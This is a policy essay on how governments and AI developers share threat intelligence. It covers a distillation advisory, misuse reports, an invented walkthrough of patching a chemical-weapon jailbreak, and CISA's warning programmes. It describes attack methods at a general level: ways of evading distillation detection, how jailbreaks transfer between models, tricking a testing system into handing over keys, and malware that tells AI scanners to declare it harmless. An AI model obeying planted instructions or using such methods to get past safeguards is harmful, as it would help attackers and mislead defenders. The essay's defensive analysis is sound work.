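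Much of the advisory is about the culprits. NSA, CISA and FBI list the American models each company copied and the skills it was after. Moonshot, for example, used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and Alibaba copied Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models' customer service. These details could help a diplomat or a lawyer preparing a case, but an engineer can't use them to work out which accounts to block.

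The signs of distillation would be more useful to the engineer. The agencies advise looking for accounts whose use is out of proportion to their subscription, and for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the technical sections, which also list accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands or millions of questions on one topic.

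These are usable, but they are more misuse patterns than indicators. SecureWorld's summary mentions no email domain, network address or account name that a developer could search for immediately. An honest company whose business is comparing models might also switch often and ask many questions. A mistake could harm such a customer, because the agencies suggest giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them.

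The agencies may have sent developers more specific details in private, which would make sense because the Chinese companies can also read a public advisory. Some of the public details look careless. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. An analyst who trusted those dates might search the wrong months of logs.

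Developers already knew much of the rest. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had named three of the six companies on 23 February, more than six months earlier.

| | Anthropic, February 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies accused | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | The same three, and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI |
| Models copied | Claude | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok |
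| Scale | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts | Billions of tokens (pieces of text) across millions of exchanges |
| Signs in the accounts | Shared payment methods, identical patterns, coordinated timing | Similar payment and registration details, instant heavy use, frequent switching between models |
| MiniMax's reaction to a new Claude model | Redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours | Redirected traffic within 24 hours |
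| How the companies organised it | Resellers that spread traffic over thousands of accounts | Also pooled staff accounts at StepFun, software that strips identifying data, and checks for deliberately worsened answers |

Companies other than Anthropic also disclosed distillation early. According to Just Security, three leading American developers did so in February, and OpenAI told a House committee how DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions. In April the White House made its own accusation, which Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) adds that the administration planned to share intelligence with American companies.

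The last row of the table is the best evidence that the government had something to add. Anthropic can see many suspicious questions arrive, but it can't easily see the software that sends them or know that the people behind it are checking for bad answers. The checking matters because a developer that plans to worsen its answers now knows it must do so subtly. The advisory would also have been more useful to xAI, whose Grok models were among the targets, than to the Frontier Model Forum members who were already sharing information.

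SecureWorld points out that the agencies recommend sharing but name nobody to organise it and offer no legal protection for it. The Forum organises some sharing for its members, but not for the resellers, which the Chinese companies use to hide who they are.

### What companies see first

Companies are better placed than governments to detect most misuse, because it happens on the companies' own computers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include a Russian espionage campaign against more than twenty organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe, and a group in Hunan, China, that used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products. Anthropic says its own team found these operations and then passed intelligence to the authorities.

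Anthropic could see details that an intelligence agency would have struggled to get. It could watch as the Russian group had AI agents test its malware against security products, rewriting and retesting it until none of them detected it. A government that obtained a copy of the finished malware might have guessed that this had happened.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar trend in the last quarter of 2025, with attackers increasingly using AI to conduct reconnaissance, deceive people and develop malware. OpenAI has also published reports on misuse.

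Anthropic's report also gives defenders more to search for than the distillation advisory does, listing network addresses, web domains or other indicators for several cases. In a fraud case involving dating apps, Anthropic published domains the operators controlled and gave Apple and Google further details privately. This is a sensible way to warn people, and no authority had to organise it.

However, these reports exaggerate how much companies see, because a company can report only what it has detected. A spy who used Claude for six months without arousing suspicion wouldn't be in them. Companies may also leave out tips from intelligence agencies, because the agencies want to protect their sources. The reports are good evidence that developers find a lot of serious misuse by themselves, but we can learn little from them about how much developers miss.

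The Russian case also shows why indicators go out of date quickly. If agents can rebuild malware whenever a security product detects it, a bulletin describing last week's version may be useless by the time an agency approves it. Patterns such as those in the distillation advisory take more work to use but should last longer, so an agency that is slow to issue bulletins would do better to concentrate on them.

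### Misuse across several companies

The dating apps are a good test of whether a government could see what single companies miss. A studio in China ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas on the apps talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the personas' messages. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the real people the studio hired to make video calls, and a third model made the profile pictures.

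In any one conversation, Claude seemed to be taking part in an ordinary role-play. The company that made the small model saw even less, since its model mostly suggested short replies. Anthropic could work out the rest because the studio had also used Claude to build the apps. Anthropic then told the other companies what it had found.

So one well-placed developer was enough, and the companies didn't need a government to combine their evidence. They might need one if a studio built its apps with one company's model and ran the personas on another's. But an authority could combine the two halves of the evidence only if each company found its half suspicious enough to report, and the laws in California and New York would not require a report about a dating scam.

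The attacks by a criminal group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 are a stronger argument for a central channel. The group tricked an AI company's automated testing system into handing over its keys to several developers' models, then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. A warning after the first two or three attacks would have been very valuable to the other companies. Many of them were probably too small to know whom to call at Anthropic, but a CERT's job includes warning organizations it has never dealt with.

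The distillation advisory covers four American developers, which makes it the best public example so far of an authority combining information about several developers. The government probably got some of that information from the developers themselves. Anthropic had been sharing its technical indicators with the authorities since at least February.

### Who the user is, and what makes a weapon

A government's advantage over a developer is greatest when the evidence lies outside the user's conversation with the model. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, so that it would spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work could help develop vaccines, but Anthropic was also worried about where it would happen, because the application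 named a military research institute.

Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer them. The platform's developers had it send a competitor's model the questions that Claude might refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the affected AI companies and governments, but the operator returned within days under new identities. A developer can keep closing accounts, but it can't find out what the institute is doing in its laboratories, which an intelligence agency might be able to do.

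In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly with the stated aim of finding medicines. The classifier let most of this through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could not tell from the science alone whether the researchers wanted painkillers or poisons. In one case, part of its concern came from international assessments of how well the country kept its weapons commitments. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from a region where it isn't available, so it did not have to judge the researchers' intent.

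A government could help developers a great deal with a short official notice. It could warn them, for example, that a particular institute works on incapacitating agents for its army, and advise them to look closely at requests about a certain family of toxins. It would need to write the notice carefully, because developers might otherwise cut off a university department with a similar name from a tool it uses for honest research.

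Anthropic already gets knowledge of nuclear weapons through its partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration, and it says early results show the partnership is working. The government's lead is smaller in biology because much of the research is public and companies can hire the people who do it.

Some secret weapons knowledge is poorly suited to bulletins. The physics of a nuclear bomb changes very little from year to year, so a developer needs patient help with building and testing a classifier more than urgent warnings. A bulletin becomes worthwhile when something changes, such as the step at which a weapons programme is stuck.

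## How a warning becomes a safeguard

A bulletin protects people only if developers change something after reading it. An invented example shows how much work that takes.

On Monday 5 April 2027, a government testing body sends a bulletin to twelve AI developers. Its staff have found a jailbreak that disguises questions about toxic chemicals as an innocent task, and two companies' models have answered in dangerous detail. The testers also think a small group has started using the jailbreak, and they know which email domain the group uses to register accounts. One recipient, Alder, makes a model the testers haven't tried.

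### What the bulletin contains

The testers write a two-page document and a machine-readable version in STIX, the format MITRE's scheme uses for AI incidents. The standards body OASIS (2021) publishes STIX, which it developed from a specification contributed by the US Department of Homeland Security. A companion standard, TAXII, governs how computers exchange STIX messages.

A STIX message is a set of linked entries, each describing something such as an attacker, the attacker's method or a sign that reveals the attacker. The use cases in OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* cover most of what this bulletin needs, including indicators, confidence, recommended actions and data markings, which limit who may see an entry. The testers can name the method using the vocabulary in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026).

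| Field | In the example | How STIX could carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected models | Two named models, with the date of each test; others untested | A software entry with name and version |
| Description | What the technique does and what it unlocks | An attack pattern entry |
| Sample or signature | Thirty prompts; one email domain | A file for the prompts; an indicator for the domain |
| Confidence | High that the jailbreak works; moderate that the group is using it | A number from 0 to 100 on each entry |
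| Severity | High, with the testers' reasons | No standard field, so it needs an extension |
| Expiry date | 30 days for the domain; review the technique after six months | An end date on the indicator; an extension for the review date |
| Sharing label | Only staff who work on safeguards at the twelve companies | A data marking |

The test dates matter because a developer can change a model's safeguards without renaming the model. Rating each claim separately also helps, because the testers have seen the jailbreak work but know about the group only from a tip.

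An indicator contains a pattern, which compares something a defender has observed with a fixed value. OASIS's guide to good practice says that authors can combine comparisons with "and" or "or", or require one event to follow another. Patterns work well for email domains but badly for prompts, because an attacker can reword a prompt and keep its meaning, as the threat intelligence blog dogesec points out. The most useful signature of a jailbreak is therefore a set of examples that a developer can use to train a classifier.

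*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) recommends separating the signs defenders can search for from the description of the technique, and sharing structured records instead of piles of prompts. The first recommendation is easy to follow, but the second is harder because Alder needs some prompts to train on. The testers could put those prompts in a separate file that fewer people can open. Deleting the chemical question from each prompt would not make the file safe, since anyone could insert another question.

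Twelve developers could manage without STIX. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) calls STIX adoption fragmented because the standard is complex and hard to implement, and cites an analysis of about six million STIX entries which found that 38 per cent were substantially redundant. A clear document and a file of samples would be enough for one bulletin a month. STIX becomes worthwhile when bulletins arrive every day.

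### Testing the jailbreak on another model

Alder's security team first phones a known contact at the testing body to confirm the bulletin is real, because a forged one could trick the company into blocking honest customers. Then it runs each of the thirty prompts twenty times on its own model, since a prompt that fails nine times may work on the tenth.

It is hard to predict whether the jailbreak will work. In early experiments, researchers built prompts on two small open models and tried them on commercial ones. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), the prompts worked more than 45 per cent of the time on Claude-1 and GPT-4, and more than 85 per cent on GPT-3.5. Those models are now several generations old.

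Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict whether a jailbreak that works on one model will work on another. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, tried all 10,329 combinations on 20 open-weight models, and collected ten answers to each. A jailbreak was more likely to carry over if it worked strongly and consistently on the first model and if the two models were similar. They measured similarity by checking whether the same harmless prompts were close to one another in both models' representations. They found no very similar pair of models where strong jailbreaks carried over poorly, but some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks.

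In one experiment, training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions made the two more alike, and jailbreaks built on the imitator then worked better on the original. Such training is a form of distillation, so an attacker could use a distilled copy of Claude to develop attacks on Claude. Developers of distilled models may also have good reason to read bulletins about the originals.

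Even models trained almost identically can differ in which attack works best on them. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Some pairs had learned from the same data and had the same kind of safety training, but started from different random settings and read the data in a different order. The same attack template, out of 91, worked best on both models in only 27 per cent of these pairs. Yet the tenth of prompts that most often broke one model broke the other about 93 per cent as often. So Alder should try all thirty prompts, including those that worked less well on the models the testers used.

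In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) offer a rougher check by listing the 50 clearest jailbreak failures for each of eight open models. Of the prompts on these lists, 241 appeared on only one and 68 on at least two. The true overlap is probably larger, because each list contained only the clearest failures.

These studies tested open models without the safeguard classifiers that companies put around their best products, so Alder can't learn from them how often a trick that beats one company's classifier also beats another's. In the two models that FAR.AI broke, experts who chose how to combine techniques found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as a random search did, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). If the thirty prompts fail on Alder's model, a specialist should therefore try variations before the company decides that the model is safe.

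In the example, eleven of the thirty prompts work at least once.

### From a few examples to a patched classifier

Alder's chemists confirm that the answers would help someone make the chemical, and that older models and search engines don't give the same help. On a severity scale like the one Anthropic has drafted, this jailbreak would rate as severe. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to have a team watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

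As temporary measures, Alder can block prompts that contain telltale wording from the samples and make its existing chemistry classifier stricter on Monday afternoon. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, and it can widen or narrow that margin. Both measures are crude, so Alder starts on a proper patch the same day.

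The basic method dates from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few. The researchers tested six families on three models, placing a classifier in front of each model to check what users typed. For each family that worked on a model, they gave the defence as few as one successful example. Another language model then summarised the trick and tried to write 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers trained the classifier on these imitations and on harmless questions from real users.

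With one example from each family, the trained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks from the same families more than 240-fold, and that of variants it had never seen more than 15-fold. Much of the reduction came from the imitations. Without them, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12 per cent of the time on average, compared with 1.3 per cent when the researchers used all 1,000. The team also tested automatically written text filters, much like Alder's first temporary measure. These worked well on attacks like the examples but lost more of their effect on variants.

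The attackers in this experiment could not study the patched classifier and try again, which real attackers would do. The harmless questions used for training and testing also came from the same collection, which probably made the new classifier look a little less intrusive than it would be in practice.

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has since used a similar method in a commercial product, which Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Sangfor's staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Software does most of the rest:

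- Several language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless, in about five hours.
- A checking system removes faulty examples and keeps mainly those that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about. This takes three hours.
- The company retrains the classifier in six hours, and tests it on both the new threat and older ones before releasing it.

The whole cycle takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs a second kind of training. Doing the same work by hand took Sangfor 40 to 90 hours. The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats from April to June 2026. It failed on an attack in a language in which the models could not write good examples.

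The harmless half of the training data keeps such a classifier usable. When Sangfor trained its classifier to block requests for help with gambling, it included questions from people who wanted to discourage gambling. The classifier then caught 99 per cent of harmful gambling requests, up from 43 per cent, and blocked 1.5 per cent of harmless ones, down from 18 per cent. The old classifier already caught 97 per cent of role-play jailbreaks, but it also blocked two thirds of innocent role-play. Retraining cut that to under 2 per cent, so a good warning can reduce false alarms as well as missed attacks.

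These are the company's own results for a small classifier that handles only single exchanges, though the company tested it mostly on real customer traffic. Sangfor kept a human check at the start of each cycle to prevent attackers from corrupting the system's training with invented threats. Alder's phone call to the testing body serves the same purpose.

More training examples aren't enough to stop some attacks, so the classifier has to be redesigned. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two broad kinds of attack that got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which examined prompts and answers separately. Anthropic replaced them with one that reads an answer together with the conversation that led to it. People trying to break the new system found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as before.

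The company then reduced the computation needed for screening. A simple check on the model's internal signals now covers all traffic, and a larger classifier examines only suspicious traffic. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version and found one serious weakness, but no universal jailbreak. Because they could learn from failed attempts, this is stronger evidence of lasting protection than the 2024 experiment. However, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks in an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

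A fast patch also helps only if the attacker still needs more answers when it arrives. Peng and colleagues warn that patching quickly may be inadequate if a single answer can cause great harm. In the example, the group would need weeks of advice to make the chemical, so a patch on Tuesday could still stop them.

### The cost of false alarms

By Tuesday afternoon Alder has a new classifier and must decide whether to switch it on. Alder's model receives 100 million requests a day, and 100 of them use the jailbreak. The classifier catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of all other requests. It would block 99 attacks a day (100 × 0.99) and about 100,000 harmless requests (99,999,900 × 0.001), or roughly 1,000 harmless requests for every attack.

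Catching more attacks would hardly change this, because even a perfect classifier would stop only one more. Cutting the false alarm rate would help far more. Alder could use a first check that uses little compute to pick out requests that might involve chemistry. If it picked out 1 per cent of traffic, the new classifier would examine a million requests a day and, at the same error rate, wrongly block about 1,000. The first check would also have to recognise disguised questions, or the attacks would never reach the classifier.

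Anthropic's two-stage system shows that low blocking rates are possible. In a trial on real traffic, its first check sent about 5.5 per cent of requests to the second stage, and the whole system would have blocked 0.05 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for the original version. At Alder's volume, 0.05 per cent is 50,000 requests a day. If Alder's existing safeguards block that many, switching on the new classifier without a first check would triple the number of blocked requests.

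Alder can estimate how the classifier would affect customers before it blocks any requests. Anthropic ran its system for a month without blocking anything, to count what it would have blocked. Alder doesn't have a month, but it receives about four million requests in an hour, of which the classifier would flag about 4,000. Staff could read a few hundred of these by evening and see which customers would be harmed by blocking.

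Whether to block requests depends on how dangerous the misuse is and what happens to a blocked request. Blocking 100,000 harmless requests a day for a week is probably worth it to stop 99 attempts to make a chemical weapon, but clearly not to stop 99 insincere love letters. Fable passes blocked requests to a weaker model, which often does the job well enough, so the user loses less than with a flat refusal.

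The same calculation isn't possible for Anthropic's June 2026 fix because the company gave no rate for the extra false alarms. It reported only a catch rate of over 99 per cent, similar to the one in the example. Anthropic lists debugging and fixing known flaws among the benign uses it does not intend to block. If programmers make up a large share of Fable's users, even a small increase in false alarms would affect a lot of ordinary work.

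Fable's users were already complaining. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports Anthropic's estimate at launch that safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 per cent above. Two days before the government's order, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms as the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

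A developer can later narrow a safeguard it built in a hurry. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, an updated biology classifier blocks many fewer harmless requests than the one Fable launched with. The review date in the bulletin gives Alder a reason to narrow its safeguard too. If nobody has tried the jailbreak for six months, the company could test whether a looser setting still stops it.

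### Past logs, suspicious accounts and the reply

Alder also wants to know who used the jailbreak before Monday. It could run the new classifier over the past month's requests if it kept them, but organisations rarely keep prompts as carefully as their other security records, according to dogesec. The classifier would also produce about three million false alarms on the month's three billion requests, far more than anyone could read.

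The email domain narrows the search to forty accounts, and the classifier flags requests from nine of them. An analyst reads the flagged conversations and finds that six of the nine accounts used the jailbreak. Two of the six paid with the same card as a seventh account, which was registered at a different domain and also belongs to the group.

Analysts could test doubtful prompts with a method from *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025). The method separates a suspected jailbreak from the question it carries, attaches the jailbreak to questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers. It missed more of the familiar attacks than a trained classifier did, but it caught some new kinds that the classifier didn't recognise. It wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts, which is too many for automatic blocking but acceptable for giving an analyst leads.

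Alder should not suspend an account because of a single flag, since only about one flagged request in a thousand is an attack. Several flags are better evidence, but a chemistry teacher who asks similar questions all term could also be flagged several times, so somebody should read the conversations before an account is suspended. The authority should also state in the bulletin whether it wants accounts closed at once, because closing them would alert the group.

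On Wednesday Alder tells the testing body that eleven prompts worked, that it found seven accounts, that its patch is running, and that the group also uses a second email domain. STIX has an entry for this kind of reply, called a sighting, which records that a recipient has seen the threat described. A reply of "we tested this and found nothing" would also be useful. With twelve replies, the authority can tell which models are vulnerable, warn everyone about the second domain and withdraw anything that proved wrong. If nobody replies, it can't tell whether the bulletin stopped an attack or was never opened.

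### Which warnings last, and who can use them

The thirty prompts and the email domain will lose their value first, because the group can reword a prompt in minutes and register a new domain in an hour. After Anthropic banned the life sciences platform in 2026, its operator returned within days under new identities.

Jailbreak techniques can stay recognisable for months. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and tested it on later ones. It missed 0.2 per cent at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. When they retrained a detector every week on its own labels, with no new human ones, it missed only 0.3 per cent and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts, because most of the jailbreaks changed gradually. The data are old, and the researchers assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. They also found that this kind of retraining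 fails against a completely new technique, which is when a developer most needs an outside warning.

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* discusses malware that contained an instruction telling AI security tools to declare it harmless. The trick failed on the models that the security firm Check Point tested. The attempt is still worth recording because more skilful attackers will probably have the same goal and hide their instructions in the same place.

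| Warning | Likely useful life | What a deployer can do | What an open-weight developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts | Days or weeks | Search its own logs; add a temporary filter | Test its models; pass samples to companies that host them |
| Account details | Days | Find and suspend its own users | Little, unless it also hosts the model |
| Techniques | Months | Train or update its own classifier; limit what its AI agents may do | Release an updated classifier or a patched model |
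| Actors' goals | Possibly years | Decide which features need closer monitoring | Change the training and testing of the next model |

Deployers also need account details. If the group used the jailbreak through a homework app built on Alder's model, Alder might see only the app's account. The app's owner would have to find the person behind the requests, so Alder or the authority would need to give the owner the domain.

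A deployer usually can't retrain the developer's model but can put its own classifier in front of it. Many such classifiers are free to download, and their performance depends heavily on further training. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) reports that the popular classifier LlamaGuard3-8B correctly separated safe from unsafe requests 70 per cent of the time as supplied and 88 per cent after extra training. Retraining a large general classifier for each new threat is expensive, so the paper proposes sending requests to smaller specialised ones.

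Deployers also control what their systems may do. Dogesec observes that the same malicious prompt can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, because the products can do different things. If a bulletin describes a new way of hijacking AI agents, an insurer can stop its agent from emailing customer records the same afternoon, without training a model.

Open-weight developers can't change downloaded copies, but they can publish a patch and ask the companies that host the model to install it. *PatchBench* tested four methods that alter a model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. For each harmful prompt, Canesse and colleagues wrote 19 variants that a good patch should block and 10 harmless prompts, similar in wording or structure, that it should let through.

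On Google's small Gemma 4B model, the least selective method raised the share of harmful prompts refused from 18 to 87 per cent, but it cut the share of similar but harmless prompts answered from 99 to 28 per cent. A more selective method blocked a slightly larger share of the harmful prompts and still let the model answer 87 per cent of the harmless ones. On Llama 8B, none of the four methods let the model answer more than 74 per cent of the harmless prompts.

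Ordinary tests can miss this damage. One patch lowered Llama 8B's score on a standard general-knowledge test by less than a tenth of a point, but the share of harmless requests it answered among those resembling harmful ones fell by 26 points. A host that checked only the test score would install the patch and learn of the damage from its customers. Authorities could help by including a few of these harmless requests with each set of harmful samples, so that every recipient can check for the problem before deploying a patch.

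## What government threat sharing has achieved in cybersecurity

Real recipients of cybersecurity warnings usually respond more slowly than the invented Alder, and many do nothing. CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have run warning programmes long enough to show which kinds of warning people use. However, most published figures are for warnings sent, and very few are for attacks prevented.

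### Automated Indicator Sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free and voluntary program, began in 2016, after a 2015 law required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a way for companies and government to exchange cyber threat information. Suppose a bank discovers that malware on its computers is sending data to a network address. The bank's software sends that address to CISA in the STIX format. An automated check looks for personal information and refers doubtful cases to an analyst. CISA then passes the address to the other participants without naming the bank, and their firewalls can block it before anyone has read a report. CISA also adds its own indicators, some taken from secret intelligence after analysts have removed the sensitive background.

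The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, has reviewed this work five times. The latest review, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives these figures:

| Year | Organisations connected | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
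| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* describes the inspector general's 2024 review of the collapse in sharing after 2020. Sharing fell by 93 per cent in two years, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. The agency had unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS. CISA had no strategy for recruiting participants, and in May 2022 it stopped promoting AIS without explaining why. One major organisation found out about the service only through its own research. CISA also couldn't tell the reviewers how much AIS cost.

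The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one cybersecurity platform, which joined in March of that year and supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 per cent of those in the federal one. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the total probably counts the same ones twice. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

The volume of shared indicators is a poor measure of their usefulness. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports interviews with eight participants, who generally said the information was not consistently useful. Most indicators came with too little context to act on. A participant might receive a network address without learning why it had been flagged or whether attackers still used it. Some addresses were harmless, and a company that automatically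 blocked one could have cut itself off from a legitimate supplier.

CISA responded by keeping a list of known harmless items that AIS should never send out. In March 2022 it added a score that shows whether other sources support an indicator. The private companies that spoke to the inspector general for the 2025 review called AIS useful and effective. But only ten of the 135 participants the reviewers approached gave feedback, and those who had lost interest in the service were probably the least likely to reply.

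By 2025 CISA could state the system's cost, about $1 million a month. That comes to roughly $115,000 a year for each organisation connected in 2024, though many more receive the data through an ISAC or a commercial security product. At least some agencies still rely on the system, including the Energy Department, according to DOE OIG (2026).

CISA itself concluded that it had put too much weight on speed. Michael Duffy, then an associate director there, wrote that when AIS began, "the priority was speed" because many organisations had no other source of threat intelligence. A decade later they could buy plenty of it, and Duffy says in *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity* that defenders still need speed but value context, precision and tailored advice more than volume and speed alone.

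CISA also stopped sharing classified indicators, which bears on Hersman's plan for a secret channel to AI companies. In 2023 it sent 2,315 of them to a small number of critical infrastructure companies. DHS OIG reports that CISA closed the service that December because it decided that any assumed successes did not justify the cost of the technology and staff. Nearly 2,000 people in the private sector then held active clearances through the department, so a lack of cleared readers was not the main problem. However, Hersman wants to share a few detailed assessments of weapons programmes, which could be far more useful to an AI developer than a secret list of network addresses is to a power company.

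### The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue

CISA's most widely used warning is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a public list of software flaws that attackers are using, which it launched in November 2021. Researchers report tens of thousands of new flaws a year, but a study that CISA cites found that attackers were using less than 4 per cent of known flaws.

A flaw must meet three conditions to enter CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. It must have a CVE number, CISA must have evidence that attackers have tried to exploit it, and affected organisations must be able to do something about it. Each entry names the product, describes the flaw and the required action, and sets a deadline that binds federal civilian agencies and is advisory for everyone else. By March 2026 the catalogue had more than 1,200 entries, according to *KEVGraph* (2026). *Vulnerability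 Management Chaining* (2025) points out that its main weakness is that a flaw can enter only after somebody has been attacked, and targeted attacks may never become public.

The most detailed study of whether organisations fix listed flaws faster is *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), from Bitsight, a company that scans the internet and rates organisations' security. It covers more than a million organisations and about a fifth of the catalogue, the part that Bitsight could detect from outside. Half of all detections of listed flaws were gone within 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws.

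That comparison overstates the catalogue's effect, because nearly 60 per cent of the listed flaws in the sample were rated critical, the top severity, against 30 per cent of the others. Organisations would have fixed many of the listed flaws quickly anyway. When Edwards compared flaws of equal severity, organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones, and listed high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast. Listing made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws.

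CISA may not have caused even these smaller gaps. Attackers were already using the listed flaws, so the press and the software's makers were probably urging customers to fix them too. Bitsight also measured from when it first detected a flaw at an organisation, which could be long before CISA listed it. The study is good evidence that people fix listed flaws faster, but weaker evidence that the list is the reason.

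A fairer comparison is between federal agencies and other organisations, since both see the same entries but only the agencies must act on them. The agencies fixed 63 per cent more flaws by the deadline. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, they met it 54 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for other organisations. Agencies may differ in other ways, such as having more security staff, but an order does seem to have more effect than a warning alone, which is all a threat bulletin to AI developers would provide.

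Organisations are now falling behind in fixing the flaws the catalogue lists. CyberScoop reports that the telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they fully fixed 26 per cent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, though this can't be compared with Bitsight's 174 days because the two companies measure it differently. One cause is the growing number of flaws to patch, which IT Brew's *By the numbers* puts at a median of 16 listed flaws per organisation in 2025, up from 11. Verizon also says attackers are using AI to exploit known flaws within hours.

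In June 2026, CISA issued a new directive that tells agencies to fix the riskiest flaws fast and lets them put off the rest. CISA (2026) says it harmonises and improves the directive behind the catalogue. Agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it is on an exposed system, is already under attack, can be exploited automatically and gives an attacker full control, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. They had 180 days to prepare, until early December 2026, so it is too soon to know whether they can meet that deadline. The catalogue continues, but being on it no longer makes a flaw equally urgent for every agency.

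### Warnings to one organisation at a time

A ransomware gang often spends hours or days inside a network before it locks the files. CISA tries to warn victims during that time through its pre-ransomware notifications. It relies on tips from people outside the government, such as security researchers, and says that without them "there are no notifications." If a tip describes signs that a gang has got into a school district's network, for example, a member of CISA's field staff in that region contacts the district and explains what to do. If the victim is abroad, CISA goes through that country's CERT.

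The programme grew quickly. CISA sent more than 1,200 notifications in 2023, including over 150 to American healthcare organisations and 294 shared with 27 partner countries, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It sent 2,131 in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA's 2024 Review Highlights Major Efforts in Cybersecurity Industry Collaboration*.

DeGrazia, in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, reports more than 4,300 notifications since late 2022 and an estimated $9 billion in damage potentially prevented. That is about $2 million per notification. The estimate could be right if most recipients were about to suffer a serious attack and the warning stopped it, but some would have noticed the intruder themselves, and others presumably got the warning too late. A count of the recipients that removed the intruder in time would be much more convincing than the dollar figure.

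Through a related programme, CISA looks for flaws that ransomware gangs often use and warns the owners of affected devices. According to Campus Technology's *CISA's New Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot Helping Organizations Avoid Incidents* (2023), the warning includes the device's make and model, its network address, how CISA detected the flaw, and how to deal with it. The owner can email CISA to check that the sender is genuine. A small-town IT manager could act on such a warning without knowing anything about the gang.

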